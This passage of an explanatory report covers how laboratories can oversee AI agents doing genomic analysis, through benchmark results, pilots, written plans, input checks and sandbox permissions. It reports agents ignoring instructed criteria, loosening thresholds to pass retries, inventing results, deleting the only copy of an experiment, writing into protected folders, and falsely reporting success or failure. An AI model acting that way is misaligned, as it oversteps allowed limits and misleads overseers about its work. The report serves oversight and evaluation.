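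Agents' scores on open-ended analysis questions can rise quickly. The original BixBench, which FutureHouse built to test agents on such analysis, has about 300 open-answer questions on more than 50 analysis scenarios, according to Codesota's *BixBench*, which lists GPT-4o at 17 percent in February 2025. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.5 at 81 percent in June 2026, a figure OpenAI reported itself. People have also verified a subset of 50 questions, presumably because some of the original questions or answers were in doubt. Wizwand's *Quantitative reasoning and autonomous analysis on BixBench Human Verified-50* lists scores of 82 to 83 percent on that subset in May 2026. On the unverified questions, an agent may lose points for a correct answer or gain them for repeating an error in the answer key.

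### Choosing a method for flawed data

Many real requests specify neither the method nor the faults in the data. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests this situation with 103 simulated problems from OpenAI and the genetics company Herasight. The agent receives messy files and the definition of a quantity to estimate, and must find the faults and choose the method itself. Each problem has three to 13 decision points, where a plausible but wrong choice changes the later analysis and the answer.

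One problem is to estimate how much each copy of a genetic variant would raise LDL cholesterol in 520 people invited to a study if none of them took medication. Only some of them came to the clinic for a blood test, and those with high cholesterol were more likely to come. Some take statins, which lower the measured value. Two of the 60 candidate variants have faulty genetic data. The data include a measurement from before treatment for 100 of the people who came.

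A correct analysis uses those 100 people to estimate everyone's untreated level, then gives more weight to the kinds of people who rarely came, so that the sample represents all 520. It removes the two faulty variants before testing the rest. The answer is variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 mg/dL per copy. Agents commonly failed by substituting a rough stand-in for the untreated level or by treating the people who stayed away as ordinary missing data, and both mistakes produce a believable number.

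GPT-5.5 solved 25 percent of these problems. Pass rates were lower on problems with seven or more decision points than on those with three or four, and they fell most for the strongest models. These results are more consistent with errors compounding across decisions than BixBench3's scores by depth are, although longer problems may also be harder in other ways.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) then rebuilt the test with 129 harder problems, and GPT-5.5's score fell to 12 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 29 percent, and the best model from outside OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 16 percent. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the newest result, 37.1 percent for Astra. It also reports 32.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 28.7 percent in June, so more than 40 percent of the apparent gain from 28.7 to 37.1 percent came from something other than the new model. The page lists no GeneBench-Pro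 scores for rival models.

Li and Ho attribute most failures to agents noticing a warning sign but not changing the analysis enough in response. In one problem, six fragments of a protein are used to measure its abundance, but two of them respond differently from the others. GPT-5.5 corrected for several technical faults and then averaged all six. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded the two and averaged the remaining four. Li and Ho base their explanation on selected comparisons between OpenAI's own models and on what those models wrote about their reasoning. In OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, one of the outside reviewers, observes instead that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and were not cautious enough about them. Under either explanation, an agent's report that it found and handled a data problem is weak evidence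 that the final number is right.

Results on real data are no better. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* describes 21 problems in which an agent must draw a study's conclusion from near-raw measurements of individual cells. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs. GPT-5.5 passed 10 runs in each of two harnesses but solved different problems in each, so a model's score in one harness may not carry over to another.

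### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Built by | What the agent must produce | GPT-5.5 | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench | FutureHouse | Answers to about 300 questions | 81% | 81% (GPT-5.5) |
| CompBioBench | Genentech | One verifiable answer to each of 100 short problems | Not listed | 83% (GPT-5.4) |
| BixBench3 | Edison Scientific | The data files behind 20 studies, by prescribed methods | 43% | 52% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
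| scBench-Long | LatchBio | A study's conclusion from near-raw single-cell data | 16% | 25% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GeneBench-Pro | OpenAI | An estimate from flawed data, by a method of its own choice | 12% | 37% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Agents score higher on BixBench3 than on GeneBench-Pro partly because BixBench3 prescribes the method, which removes many of the decisions that agents get wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also solve about 80 percent of CompBioBench, which avoids step-by-step instructions. CompBioBench problems take minutes and need one answer, whereas a BixBench3 study takes hours and needs several files.

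The scoring rules differ as well. BixBench3 gives credit for each artifact, but a GeneBench-Pro run that gets six of seven decisions right counts as a failure. BixBench3 is strict about format. Claude Opus 5 replaced some of the required column names with its own, and the grading program treated those columns as missing. Without the three affected studies, it would have moved from seventh place to second. A person would have fixed the headings in a minute. (In their own benchmark, Fa and colleagues use a language model as the judge, which can overlook such details but can make mistakes of its own.)

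Li and Ho raise a more serious problem with tests built on real data, where a sound analysis can be marked wrong because it doesn't match the answer key. Suppose an analysis has five steps, and at each one the analyst has a 10 percent chance of making a sound choice that the key doesn't allow. A perfect analyst would pass only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and longer analyses would look harder even if nobody made a mistake. BixBench3 reduces this problem by prescribing the method, but it still inherits any errors in the original papers. GeneBench-Pro avoids it by simulating the data, but leaves out the poor documentation, large files and odd irregularities of real studies.

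Simulation doesn't guarantee a correct answer key either. The April GeneBench paper claimed that every problem had a single defensible answer, but Li and Ho later withdrew three of the 103 for fatal flaws. For GeneBench-Pro, they had 11 outside experts review 84 candidate problems. One reviewer found that the reference solution did not properly implement the method it was named after. Another traced a wrong correlation in the simulated families to a faulty formula, and in a third case the grader rejected a reasonable alternative analysis. Li and Ho fixed these problems and withdrew two others, but 47 of the final 129 had no outside review.

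Most of the builders also have a commercial interest in the results. BixBench3's authors all work for Edison Scientific, and Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* says the company uses its tests to guide development of its own agents, such as Kosmos. OpenAI built GeneBench-Pro and sells the models that score highest on it. The company used its own models to make the problems harder, which it expected to put them at a disadvantage, and it has given 50 unpublished problems to the testing firm Artificial Analysis for independent use. Anthropic also has its own test, and its *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* claims that current models perform on par with human experts. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but a builder decides which problems to include, so a result from a company with no competing model deserves more weight.

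These scores also don't measure how often an agent fails silently, which an overseer badly needs to know. An agent that reports it could not align a sample and one that invents the missing numbers can both fail the same artifact. The laboratory loses a few hours to the reported failure, but it may spend a year working on the wrong gene because of the invented numbers.

### Piloting the agent on solved analyses

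Published scores give the laboratory a starting guess at how well an agent will do. For the twelve RNA samples, with a written method and less than 100 GB of reads, the nearest test is BixBench3, so about half of the files might match what a careful analyst would produce. If the laboratory runs alignment and counting in a fixed pipeline and asks the agent a narrow question about the count matrix, the task looks more like CompBioBench, and 80 percent is a better guess. If it gives the agent the data and asks what the treatment does, the results from GeneBench-Pro and scBench-Long suggest roughly 25 to 40 percent. The laboratory can therefore improve its odds by delegating a smaller piece of the work.

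A pilot replaces the guess with evidence from the laboratory's own data. The laboratory collects finished analyses of the same kind and removes the answers from the folder. Ideally the analyses are unpublished, so that the model cannot have seen the results. The set should include some awkward cases, such as an experiment where the treatment had no effect or one with a known labeling error. Before the first run, someone writes down what will count as correct, for example the right direction of change for every gene that the laboratory later confirmed, and no more than a set number of extra genes. The agent then runs with the same model, harness, permissions and instructions that it will have in real use. The prompt wording should stay the same too, because Cyrillus Tan, another of the GeneBench-Pro reviewers, told OpenAI that it can greatly affect which analyses seem permissible.

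Afterwards, a person should read every failure, because some will be caused by errors in the laboratory's old answer. They should also read a few of the passes, because an agent can reach the right list with a flawed method.

Suppose the agent gets 18 of 20 analyses right. The observed success rate is 90 percent, but 20 is a small number. An exact 95 percent confidence interval contains every true success rate that the result does not rule out. Its lower end is the rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. That gives

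18 of 20 correct: 68 to 99 percent

so the agent might fail one analysis in three or almost none. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 would leave a lower limit of 83 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, the laboratory would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

The calculation also assumes 20 separate datasets. A laboratory with five datasets might run the agent four times on each, but an agent that misreads a sample sheet once will often misread it again. If the correlation between runs on the same dataset is 0.5, the 20 runs provide about as much information as 8 independent runs (20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8). Seven successes out of eight would give an interval from 47 to nearly 100 percent.

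Any change to the model, harness or instructions can alter the success rate, so a laboratory that upgrades its agent should repeat at least part of the pilot. At the BixBench3 average of $43 per run, 20 runs cost $860, probably less than the cost of the staff time needed to check them.

### The cost of an undetected error

The two failures in this pilot may not be equally serious. For example, the agent might have reported in one that it could not finish, and in the other delivered a clean table with the wrong genes, which passed the laboratory's usual checks. The rate of undetected errors would then be one in 20, or 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 25 percent.

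Whether that is acceptable depends on what the laboratory saves and what it stands to lose. Delegation pays as long as

loss from an undetected error < money saved per analysis / increase in the chance of such an error

Suppose an analyst needs 20 hours for the job at $100 an hour, while the agent costs $43 to run and its work takes the analyst four hours to check. Delegating saves about $1,560 per analysis. If the analyst working alone makes an undetected error 1 percent of the time, delegating raises that chance by 4 percentage points, so it saves money on average only if an undetected error costs less than about $39,000. At the upper end of the interval, the increase is 24 points and the break-even loss falls to about $6,500.

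If the gene list selects candidates for a $3,000 laboratory test that would expose a mistake, the analysis is safe to delegate on either figure. If the list determines which genes go into a $50,000 animal study, neither figure supports delegation. For losses in between, a larger pilot would help. Five undetected errors in 100 analyses would lower the upper limit to 11 percent and raise the cautious break-even to about $15,000. Better checks would also help by catching more errors. The formula doesn't work when the loss can't sensibly be given a dollar value, such as when the result will guide a patient's treatment. In that case, a qualified person should repeat the analysis independently, and the agent's version can serve as the second opinion.

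## Fixing the plan and checking the inputs before the run

A request to find the genes that a treatment changes doesn't specify a threshold, a statistical model or a reference genome, so the agent has to choose them. Putting those choices in a written plan settles them before anyone has seen a result. The plan helps only if the agent follows it and the input files match its assumptions. Tests published in 2026 give an overseer reason to check both.

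### Agents that substitute their own criteria

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) measured how well agents follow detailed instructions through a long session. Its 97 tasks, built from published studies, are divided into 662 subtasks. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time, and many build on its earlier answers. A fixed program compares each answer with an answer key and scores it from 0 to 1. Across 12 models, average scores ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5. In a second version of the test, agents were asked to retry any answer that scored below 0.7, up to three attempts in all, and the best attempt counted. Scores then ranged from 0.54 to 0.67.

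Some of the instructions leave little to interpret. One task compares two states of a kidney cell, and its first subtask is to list the 15 genes whose expression rises most and the 15 whose expression falls most. The instructions specify the measure of change to rank them by, the share of cells in which a gene must appear, and the p-value cutoff. Ranking the same genes by p-value would be an ordinary analysis, but it would produce a different list.

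To find out how agents failed, Shaked and Nagisetty had Claude Opus 5 describe every failed attempt at 150 of the subtasks and then grouped similar descriptions by computer. The ranges below show how the shares varied between models, excluding Grok 4.3, which wrote its answer from memory in half of its grouped failures.

| What the agent did | Share of grouped failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted more than the subtask asked for | 37–55% | Returned every gene below a threshold instead of a short list |
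| Used its own criterion | 22–34% | Added a fold-change cutoff that the subtask did not mention |
| Used a different procedure | 10–16% | Skipped the correction for testing many genes |
| Used prior knowledge in place of the data | 3–15% | Added well-known marker genes from memory |
| Submitted less than the subtask asked for | 4–12% | Filtered two datasets so strictly that almost nothing overlapped |

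Shaked and Nagisetty conclude that agents follow their own habits instead of the instructions, most often by selecting results with their own criterion. This is the most common failure only if it includes returning every significant gene when the subtask requires a short list, which also replaces the selection rule. Otherwise it ranks second. Together, the top two rows make up at least 59 percent of grouped failures for every model except Grok 4.3. Koch and colleagues' tags for substituted methods in BixBench3 describe much the same behavior.

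These shares are uncertain. The groups cover only 42 percent of failed attempts, and most of the others were too unusual to group. Opus 5 was fairly consistent when it tagged the same failures twice, but nobody compared its labels with a person's, and it was also one of the models under test. Agents also had to do some guessing, because the instructions barred them from asking for clarification and required them to choose the most reasonable interpretation. In a later subtask of the kidney task, for example, they had to identify the regulator whose activity is "most clearly lost", with no explanation of how to measure clarity. A laboratory can let its agent ask about such ambiguities.

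Every model scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second subtask than on the first, and scores on later subtasks almost always stayed below the first. Subtasks that depended on earlier answers also scored lower. Inherited errors would explain part of these lower scores, and later questions may be harder, but instructions from the start of a session may also lose influence as the context fills. An easy precaution is to have the harness repeat the relevant line of the plan at each step, much as Serval's reminders brought a small model back to the correct count.

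The retries raised scores by 0.09 to 0.13, but real repairs may account for only part of that gain. The agents were told only that their answer had scored too low, so an agent could loosen a threshold until its gene list passed. On multiple-choice questions, agents tended to try one option after another, and Shaked and Nagisetty left those questions out of their analysis of retries. After three attempts, only 22 to 34 percent of the remaining subtasks reached 0.7. A researcher who tells an agent that a result looks wrong and asks it to try again gives the same kind of feedback. It would be safer to name the line of the plan that the agent departed from.

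### Many defensible analyses of the same data

An agent that obeys every instruction still has to decide whatever the instructions leave open. Suppose the treatment does nothing and there are five defensible ways to analyze the RNA samples, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Even if nobody cheats, this can cause trouble when the agent, or the person reading its output, prefers an analysis that found an effect.

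Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this design with agents. They ran four models 4,946 times on the soccer data and two other datasets, and told every agent which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The valid runs still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis, and on a dataset about television news they differed on the direction of the effect.

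Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. When the prompt openly encouraged a search for supporting results, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than with the most skeptical prompt. The auditor rejected many of these runs, but part of the gap remained.

Beliefs alone had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The researchers gave each agent a short paragraph stating a view and told it to analyze the data rigorously. One of the four questions was biological: whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Agents told to believe in the effect reported larger effects than agents told to doubt it. On a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, agents given opposing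 views reached opposite conclusions. A smaller gap between them remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from how much searching each required. Miao and colleagues had every agent fit 100 models in ten rounds and choose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they used each round's results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they picked the final model. This is good evidence for settling the analysis before the agent sees any results. It is also a reason to leave the expected answer out of the prompt, since a researcher who mentions that the treatment should trigger inflammation gives the agent a view to support.

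Reviewing the finished report is a poor substitute for fixing the plan beforehand. An AI reviewer passed 86 percent of Miao and colleagues' 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as one in a published paper, so they could not tell that the agent had chosen it from 100 analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated another many-analyst study with agents and found that AI peer review did not remove the spread. The agreement it did produce seems to have come from agents imitating examples.

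It is harder to say how much a plan has to specify. Naming the quantity to estimate is not enough, since the disagreement persisted even with it named, both in Bertran and colleagues' study and in a follow-up check by Miao and colleagues. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study. The agents could depart from it where they saw fit, and their estimates clustered around the team's own. That is encouraging, but the test covered one method on one famous dataset, and the models had probably seen the published answer in training. A plan also can't list every choice. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytic choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their fixed list, and at least one of the unlisted choices changed a conclusion.

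Some analyses leave much less room for disagreement than these. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models gave different results even with identical settings, though it tested only one task. When Fa and colleagues ran their agent four times on each task, the gene lists from a DESeq2 comparison of two growth conditions in yeast had an average overlap of 0.98, while the mutation lists from a bacterial evolution experiment had no overlap. The RNA example is closer to the yeast task, although it adds a batch problem.

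### A written plan for the RNA analysis

An analysis plan specifies the data, methods, thresholds and outputs that a run must follow. For the twelve samples, it fits on one page.

```
ANALYSIS PLAN (illustrative)

Question      Which genes change expression under treatment?
Samples       All 12 in samples.csv
              Batch 1: 4 treated, 2 untreated
              Batch 2: 2 treated, 4 untreated
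Reference     GRCh38 with Ensembl release 115 annotation
Filter        Keep genes with 10 or more reads in at least 6 samples
Test          DESeq2, with batch and treatment in the model
Comparison    Treated relative to untreated
Threshold     5% false discovery rate, no minimum fold change
Output        Full table of genes tested; list of genes that pass
Pathways      Compare with the genes tested, not the whole genome
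Alternatives  Repeat with edgeR, and with no filter; report both

Agent may     Change memory, processor cores and file paths;
              retry a failed download of the same file
Agent must    Remove a sample; change the reference, filter, test,
ask before it model, comparison or threshold
Run stops if  Any input check fails
Not listed    Use the software's default and record it
No genes pass Report zero genes as the result
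```

The comparison line guards against reversed results. DESeq2 runs in the programming language R, which sorts group names alphabetically and by default treats the first group as the baseline. "Treated" comes before "untreated", so without that line every gene that rises under treatment could appear to fall. The list of significant genes would be the same, and no error would appear.

Software defaults can also conflict with the plan. DESeq2 filters out low-count genes, and by default it tunes that filter for a 10 percent false discovery rate. The agent therefore has to set the plan's 5 percent threshold in DESeq2 before the test, as well as apply it to the results afterwards.

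Fixing one analysis can hide how much the result depends on that choice, so the plan includes a line for alternatives. In Miao and colleagues' immigration data, the range of results across acceptable analyses was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. A short list of alternatives shows some of that uncertainty. Because the laboratory names the alternatives in advance and reports them all, the agent gets no extra chances to find a favorable result.

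When more is at stake, a laboratory could go further and calculate what Miao and colleagues call an m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone might reasonably have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the result, share at or above it)

Suppose the agent reports that a gene's expression doubled, and only 4 of 200 acceptable analyses find an increase that large. The m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the reported analysis is near the edge of the range of acceptable analyses. Miao and colleagues built their reference set of 4,392 analyses for about $100. However, the m-value depends on which analyses the agents try, and if they all overlook the same problem, a wrong result can look typical.

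The lower part of the plan lists decision rights, or permissions to make particular analytical choices without asking. Ang and colleagues propose recording these for data, methods, parameters, statistics, execution, interpretation and reporting. They point out that an agent may be able to change a sample filter without having the authority to alter the main analysis.

The agent can help write the plan. Before the agent opens the count data, the analyst can ask it to list every choice it expects to make and every question it has, then settle them one by one. But a good plan is only modest evidence that the run will go well. When Fa and colleagues had a model rate plans from different agents, the ratings correlated at 0.61 with how much of the work each agent completed, and Gemini 3 Pro finished most of its pipelines despite weaker plans.

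Keeping the plan short is also worthwhile. Fa and colleagues added roughly 800 to 1,900 words of relevant but unnecessary background before each task, and completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points. In three tasks, including the yeast comparison, the agent kept restating the instructions and then quit without producing anything substantial. Each padded task ran only once, and one improved by 75 points, so the average is a rough guide.

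OmicsBench shows that agents often depart from written instructions, so the harness should compare the finished run with the plan. Corpas and colleagues suggest registering an analysis as a fixed sequence of skills and settings, which would let a program list every deviation. They haven't tested this, but even a crude version would help. In the earlier run that reported 1,412 genes, a program would have found that the analysis used eight samples instead of the planned twelve and left batch out of the model.

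The laboratory can also try the statistical test on shuffled treatment labels. There are 15 × 15 = 225 ways to assign the labels while keeping four treated samples in the first batch and two in the second. Most shuffles should yield few or no significant genes, although one that resembles the true labels will yield some. If most yield hundreds, something in the pipeline, rather than the treatment, is producing them.

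### Checking queries and reference data

An agent can fetch the wrong reference even when the plan names the right one. Most such mistakes produce no error message, so the harness needs automatic checks, which are fixed programs that test an input and can stop the run.

| Problem | Why the run continues | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated database release | The file has the expected format | Compare the release number with the plan |
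| Truncated query results | One page of results looks complete | Compare the number of records received with the total that the database reports |
| Mismatched gene identifiers | Unmatched genes drop out when tables merge | Stop if fewer than 95 percent match or if one identifier matches several genes |
| Wrong genome build | Most positions exist in both builds | Compare chromosome lengths across files |
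| Swapped labels | Alignment and counting do not use labels | Compare the labels in the test with the sample sheet, and each sample's sex and genetic variants with the donor's record |
| Population the tool was not validated on | The tool gives a score for anyone | Compare the donors' ancestry with the tool's validation record, and stop if either is missing |

An agent can easily use an outdated annotation release, because it may write a download address that was current when its model was trained. Genes can appear, disappear or change boundaries between releases, so the count matrix would be slightly wrong in ways that nobody would notice by looking at it.

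Truncation is common because many databases return results in pages. The search interface of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, for example, returns 20 matches by default, along with the total number found. If an agent searches for public samples to compare with its own and 340 exist, it may use only the first 20.

Matching genes by name is unreliable because many genes have several names. Shaked and Nagisetty give the example of CD274, also known as PD-L1 and B7-H1, and their grading program looks genes up in a database so that it accepts any valid name. Without this lookup, an agent that merges two tables by name can miss genes listed under different names. The 95 percent threshold in the table is lenient, since it would let 1,000 of 20,000 genes go missing. The check should save the list of unmatched genes, and someone should review it before drawing conclusions about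 a pathway.

Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent could combine tools that assume different genome builds, GRCh37 and GRCh38, and report variants at the wrong positions in a correctly formatted file. In at least one OmicsBench task, some attempts took gene coordinates from the wrong genome version. A program can immediately tell which build an alignment file uses from the chromosome lengths listed at the top. Chromosome 1 is 249,250,621 letters long in GRCh37 and 248,956,422 in GRCh38. If a variant file lacks these lengths, the program can compare each variant's reference letter with the letter at that position in the genome. Nearly all should match if the build is right, but many will not if it is wrong.

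Swapped labels need two checks because either the agent or the laboratory can make the swap. Comparing the labels in the statistical test with the original sample sheet catches the agent's mistakes. If someone mislabeled the tubes, the sheet itself is wrong, and the error can be detected only from the biological data. The Y-chromosome check described earlier catches only swaps between a man and a woman, so with six of each it would miss 30 of the 66 possible swaps, or 45 percent. Genetic variants in the RNA reads can distinguish any two unrelated donors if the laboratory has a DNA profile for each. If all twelve samples come from one cell line, neither method works. The plan could then name a gene that the treatment is known to switch on and stop the run if that gene is off in a treated sample.

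The population check matters most for tools that predict something about a person. A polygenic risk score estimates disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Corpas and colleagues argue that an agent asked for such a score, without instructions about population, will choose a model based mainly on people of European ancestry, because those models are the most common. The score will then be poorly calibrated for everyone else. They propose that each skill should list the populations it was validated on, and that agents should flag or refuse any use outside them. When donors' ancestry is missing from the records, a program can estimate it by comparing their variants with those of reference populations. The same concern applies to other tools, such as when an agent uses a cell-type classifier trained on healthy tissue to analyze a tumor.

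### Corrupted, decoy and empty files

Fa and colleagues' agent recognized corrupted inputs in seven of ten tasks, but that figure probably overstates how well it would do with realistic faults. In six of the seven, the researchers had replaced about 90 percent of the letters in sequencing files with N, the code for an unreadable letter, and set every quality score to zero. In the seventh, every entry in a count matrix was 777. The agent missed the other three corruptions, which were less obvious to software. These were a table of mouse gene results filled with uninformative values, a set of bacterial genomes with 1,600 extra letters inserted at random, and scrambled information about a family's members in a search for the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis. The family information contradicted the prompt, but the agent carried on and reported a wrong answer.

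The agent did not always stop when it noticed a corrupted input. In three tasks, it flagged the corruption and then tried to work around it, typically with a different analysis or a downloaded reference. In another, it continued until a program failed. A workaround may be sensible, but it changes what the analysis is based on, so the plan should list bad inputs as a reason to stop.

The decoy files showed that the agent chose its inputs carelessly. In a comparison of *Micrococcus* genomes, it opened every file with a certain ending, including one from *E. coli*. In a study of bacterial communities, it used a virus database because it was available.

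A manifest lists the files that a run may use, each with its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. Checking the inputs against the manifest catches decoys, which are not on the list, and files corrupted after the laboratory made the list, which have the wrong checksum. If the data were already bad when the laboratory made the list, the checksum will still match, so the harness also needs to test the contents. For example, it can stop the run if more than 5 percent of letters are N, if a column of measurements never varies, or if a sample has far fewer reads than the others.

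The ClawBio routine that recommended doses for 51 drugs from an empty genetic file shows why files with no data need their own check. Corpas and colleagues don't explain the fault in detail, but a likely cause is that software for predicting drug responses often assumes a gene is normal unless it finds a known variant. An empty file has no variants, so the person appears normal for every gene. A doctor who followed the report could give a standard dose to a patient who can't tolerate it.

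Corpas and colleagues retested the repaired routine but didn't report trying a partly complete file, which may be more common in practice and harder to catch. If a file covers 30 of the 50 positions that a routine needs, the routine should report the other 20 as unknown. The check has to count the positions with a usable reading, because a valid file can still lack the one that matters for a particular drug. The RNA analysis also needs to distinguish missing data from measurements. By default, DESeq2 stops with an error if a sample has no counts. But if counting breaks off partway through a sample and the agent fills in the missing genes with zeros, DESeq2 will treat those zeros as measurements. Before the test begins, the harness should therefore count how many genes in each sample have at least one read, and stop if one sample has far fewer than the others.

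## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

Agents don't always keep to what a written plan allows, but permissions apply regardless of what the model writes, because the operating system or the harness enforces them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space. It could not have done so if the directory had been read-only.

### Permissions to settle before a run

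The table gives reasonable settings for the twelve RNA samples. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and software, and a program inside it can access only the folders that someone has connected to the container. A credential is a password or access token.

| Permission | Setting for the RNA run | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Read-only, with a second copy elsewhere | The agent overwrites or deletes the reads |
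| Working folder | A new, empty folder, and the only place the agent can write | It damages another project or picks up old results |
| Container | No access to the analyst's home folder | It reads saved passwords or changes shared software |
| Network | Ensembl and one software archive during setup, then nothing | It sends data out or fetches an unplanned reference |
| Tools per step | The alignment step can run STAR but cannot edit the sample sheet | An error in one step spreads into another step's files |
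| Spending and computing | $100, 12 hours, 32 cores, 500 GB of disk | A retry loop runs up a bill or fills a shared disk |
| Credentials | A token that reads one dataset and expires after 12 hours | Someone finds the token in a log and uses it later |

In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested such an arrangement by giving an agent a read-only folder of inputs and a separate working folder of links to them. Deleting a link leaves the original file intact, but writing through a link usually changes the original, so the read-only setting is still necessary. Their software also undid failed steps automatically, which keeps the agent from using a half-written file later. The agent completed the same variant-calling analysis in 19 of 20 attempts, and in 18 of those 19 its variants matched the output of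 an expert's pipeline. The analysis covered only three samples, but the results suggest that an agent can do routine work within tight limits.

The network setting takes the most thought. The RNA run needs the internet at the start, to fetch the genome and install software, but alignment, counting and testing can all run offline. The laboratory can let the agent download what it needs, compare the files with the manifest and then disconnect the container. If the pathway search uses an online database, the list of allowed addresses can include that database. A site that accepts uploads, such as a code-sharing site, deserves more caution than a server that only provides downloads. Even when the container is disconnected, data still reaches the company that hosts the model, because the harness sends tool results there from outside the container.

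Spending limits should leave room for a difficult run. Some BixBench3 runs cost far more than $100, so the limit in the table would have stopped them. When a run reaches the limit, the harness should save its files so that a person can decide whether to extend the limit.

Folder and network rules set on the container still apply when a bug in the agent harness defeats the harness's own controls. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agent harnesses, describes such bugs, including a permission check that runs only after the action it should have blocked.

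### RADAgent, a system built around narrow permissions

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these limits in one system. The system analyzes data from RADseq, a method that sequences only the DNA next to where a particular enzyme cuts the genome, which makes it cheap to compare hundreds of animals or plants. Its pipeline has 16 steps, from raw reads to a small panel of genetic markers.

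A separate sub-agent handles each step. It starts with its own message history, receives instructions for that step alone and can call only the tools on that step's list. An ordinary program, the runtime, checks the inputs, executes the tool calls and tests that the output files exist and contain data. For some steps, it also tests whether the files meet a quality threshold, such as at least 95 percent of reads matching the genome. The next step starts only after the files pass. A sub-agent can make at most 200 tool calls per step, and if it keeps repeating the same call, the runtime sends it an instruction to stop and summarize.

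When a step keeps failing, the runtime can call a repair agent that has permission to write files. The repair agent has to settle on one cause, apply one fix and rerun the step's checks. The design bars it from the raw reads, the reference genome, the project's metadata, system software and everything outside the project folder.

All of this runs on one server, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The model has 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, so it takes up about 60 GB of a graphics processor's 80 GB of memory. Neither the genomic data nor the transcripts have to leave the laboratory.

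Guo and colleagues tested the system on 476 crayfish from 19 populations, about 101 GB of reads. They conclude that it automates the workflow reliably, but they don't report how many runs finished all 16 steps. The 16 runs they examined contain 169 step executions, but 16 complete runs would contain at least 256. Some runs may have started partway through on purpose, so the shortfall isn't a failure rate, but it leaves the claim of reliability with little support.

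The runtime did not rely on the model's reports of its own progress, which proved to be the right design. In 15 of the 169 step executions, the model reported failure or ran out of tool calls even though valid output was on disk. The runtime accepted the files and continued, which Guo and colleagues estimate saved 4.6 hours of computing.

The runtime's file checks were much weaker at catching bad output. The researchers planted 87 faults across the 16 steps, and the checks caught 39 of them, or 45 percent. The checks could detect an empty file but missed some truncated ones. A separate comparison with stored correct outputs caught all 12 files that had a valid structure but wrong numbers, but this method works only on data with known answers.

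Recovery from faults had a similar weakness. The researchers turned off the file checks and introduced five faults, of which the agents repaired three. In one of the other two cases, a file was missing and the agent kept retrying until time ran out. In the other, the agent found a corrupted file of genetic variants, substituted the wrong file and reported success.

The repair agent also tried to write where it shouldn't in two of its nine recorded uses. In one, when the reference genome was missing, the agent tried to rebuild the index inside the protected genome folder. In the other, it tried to write a table into a different project. Both attempts happened early in development, and neither altered the main dataset. An agent can ignore a written rule, so the operating system should also make protected folders read-only.

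Guo and colleagues didn't run a hosted model for comparison, so their work on RADAgent doesn't show how much less reliable the smaller model is. The best evidence comes from Fa and colleagues. The strongest open-weight model they tested, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5 percent of pipeline steps, compared with 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Other open-weight models completed as few as 65 percent. In the logs Fa and colleagues read, some open-weight models seemed more likely to get stuck in error-correction loops or stop early.

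Those models date from late 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. On BixBench3, the open-weight Kimi K3 nearly matched the best hosted model in the original comparison. The remaining obstacle is mostly hardware. A model ten times the size of RADAgent's would need about 600 GB of memory at the same precision, which would take eight such processors. A laboratory with only one processor still has to use a weaker model, and it should run its pilot on that model.

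### Human genomic data under access agreements

Repositories of human genomic data usually require a contract for access. UK Biobank and dbGaP, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs, give individual-level records only to approved researchers for approved projects. That approval doesn't automatically extend to the company that hosts the researcher's AI model.

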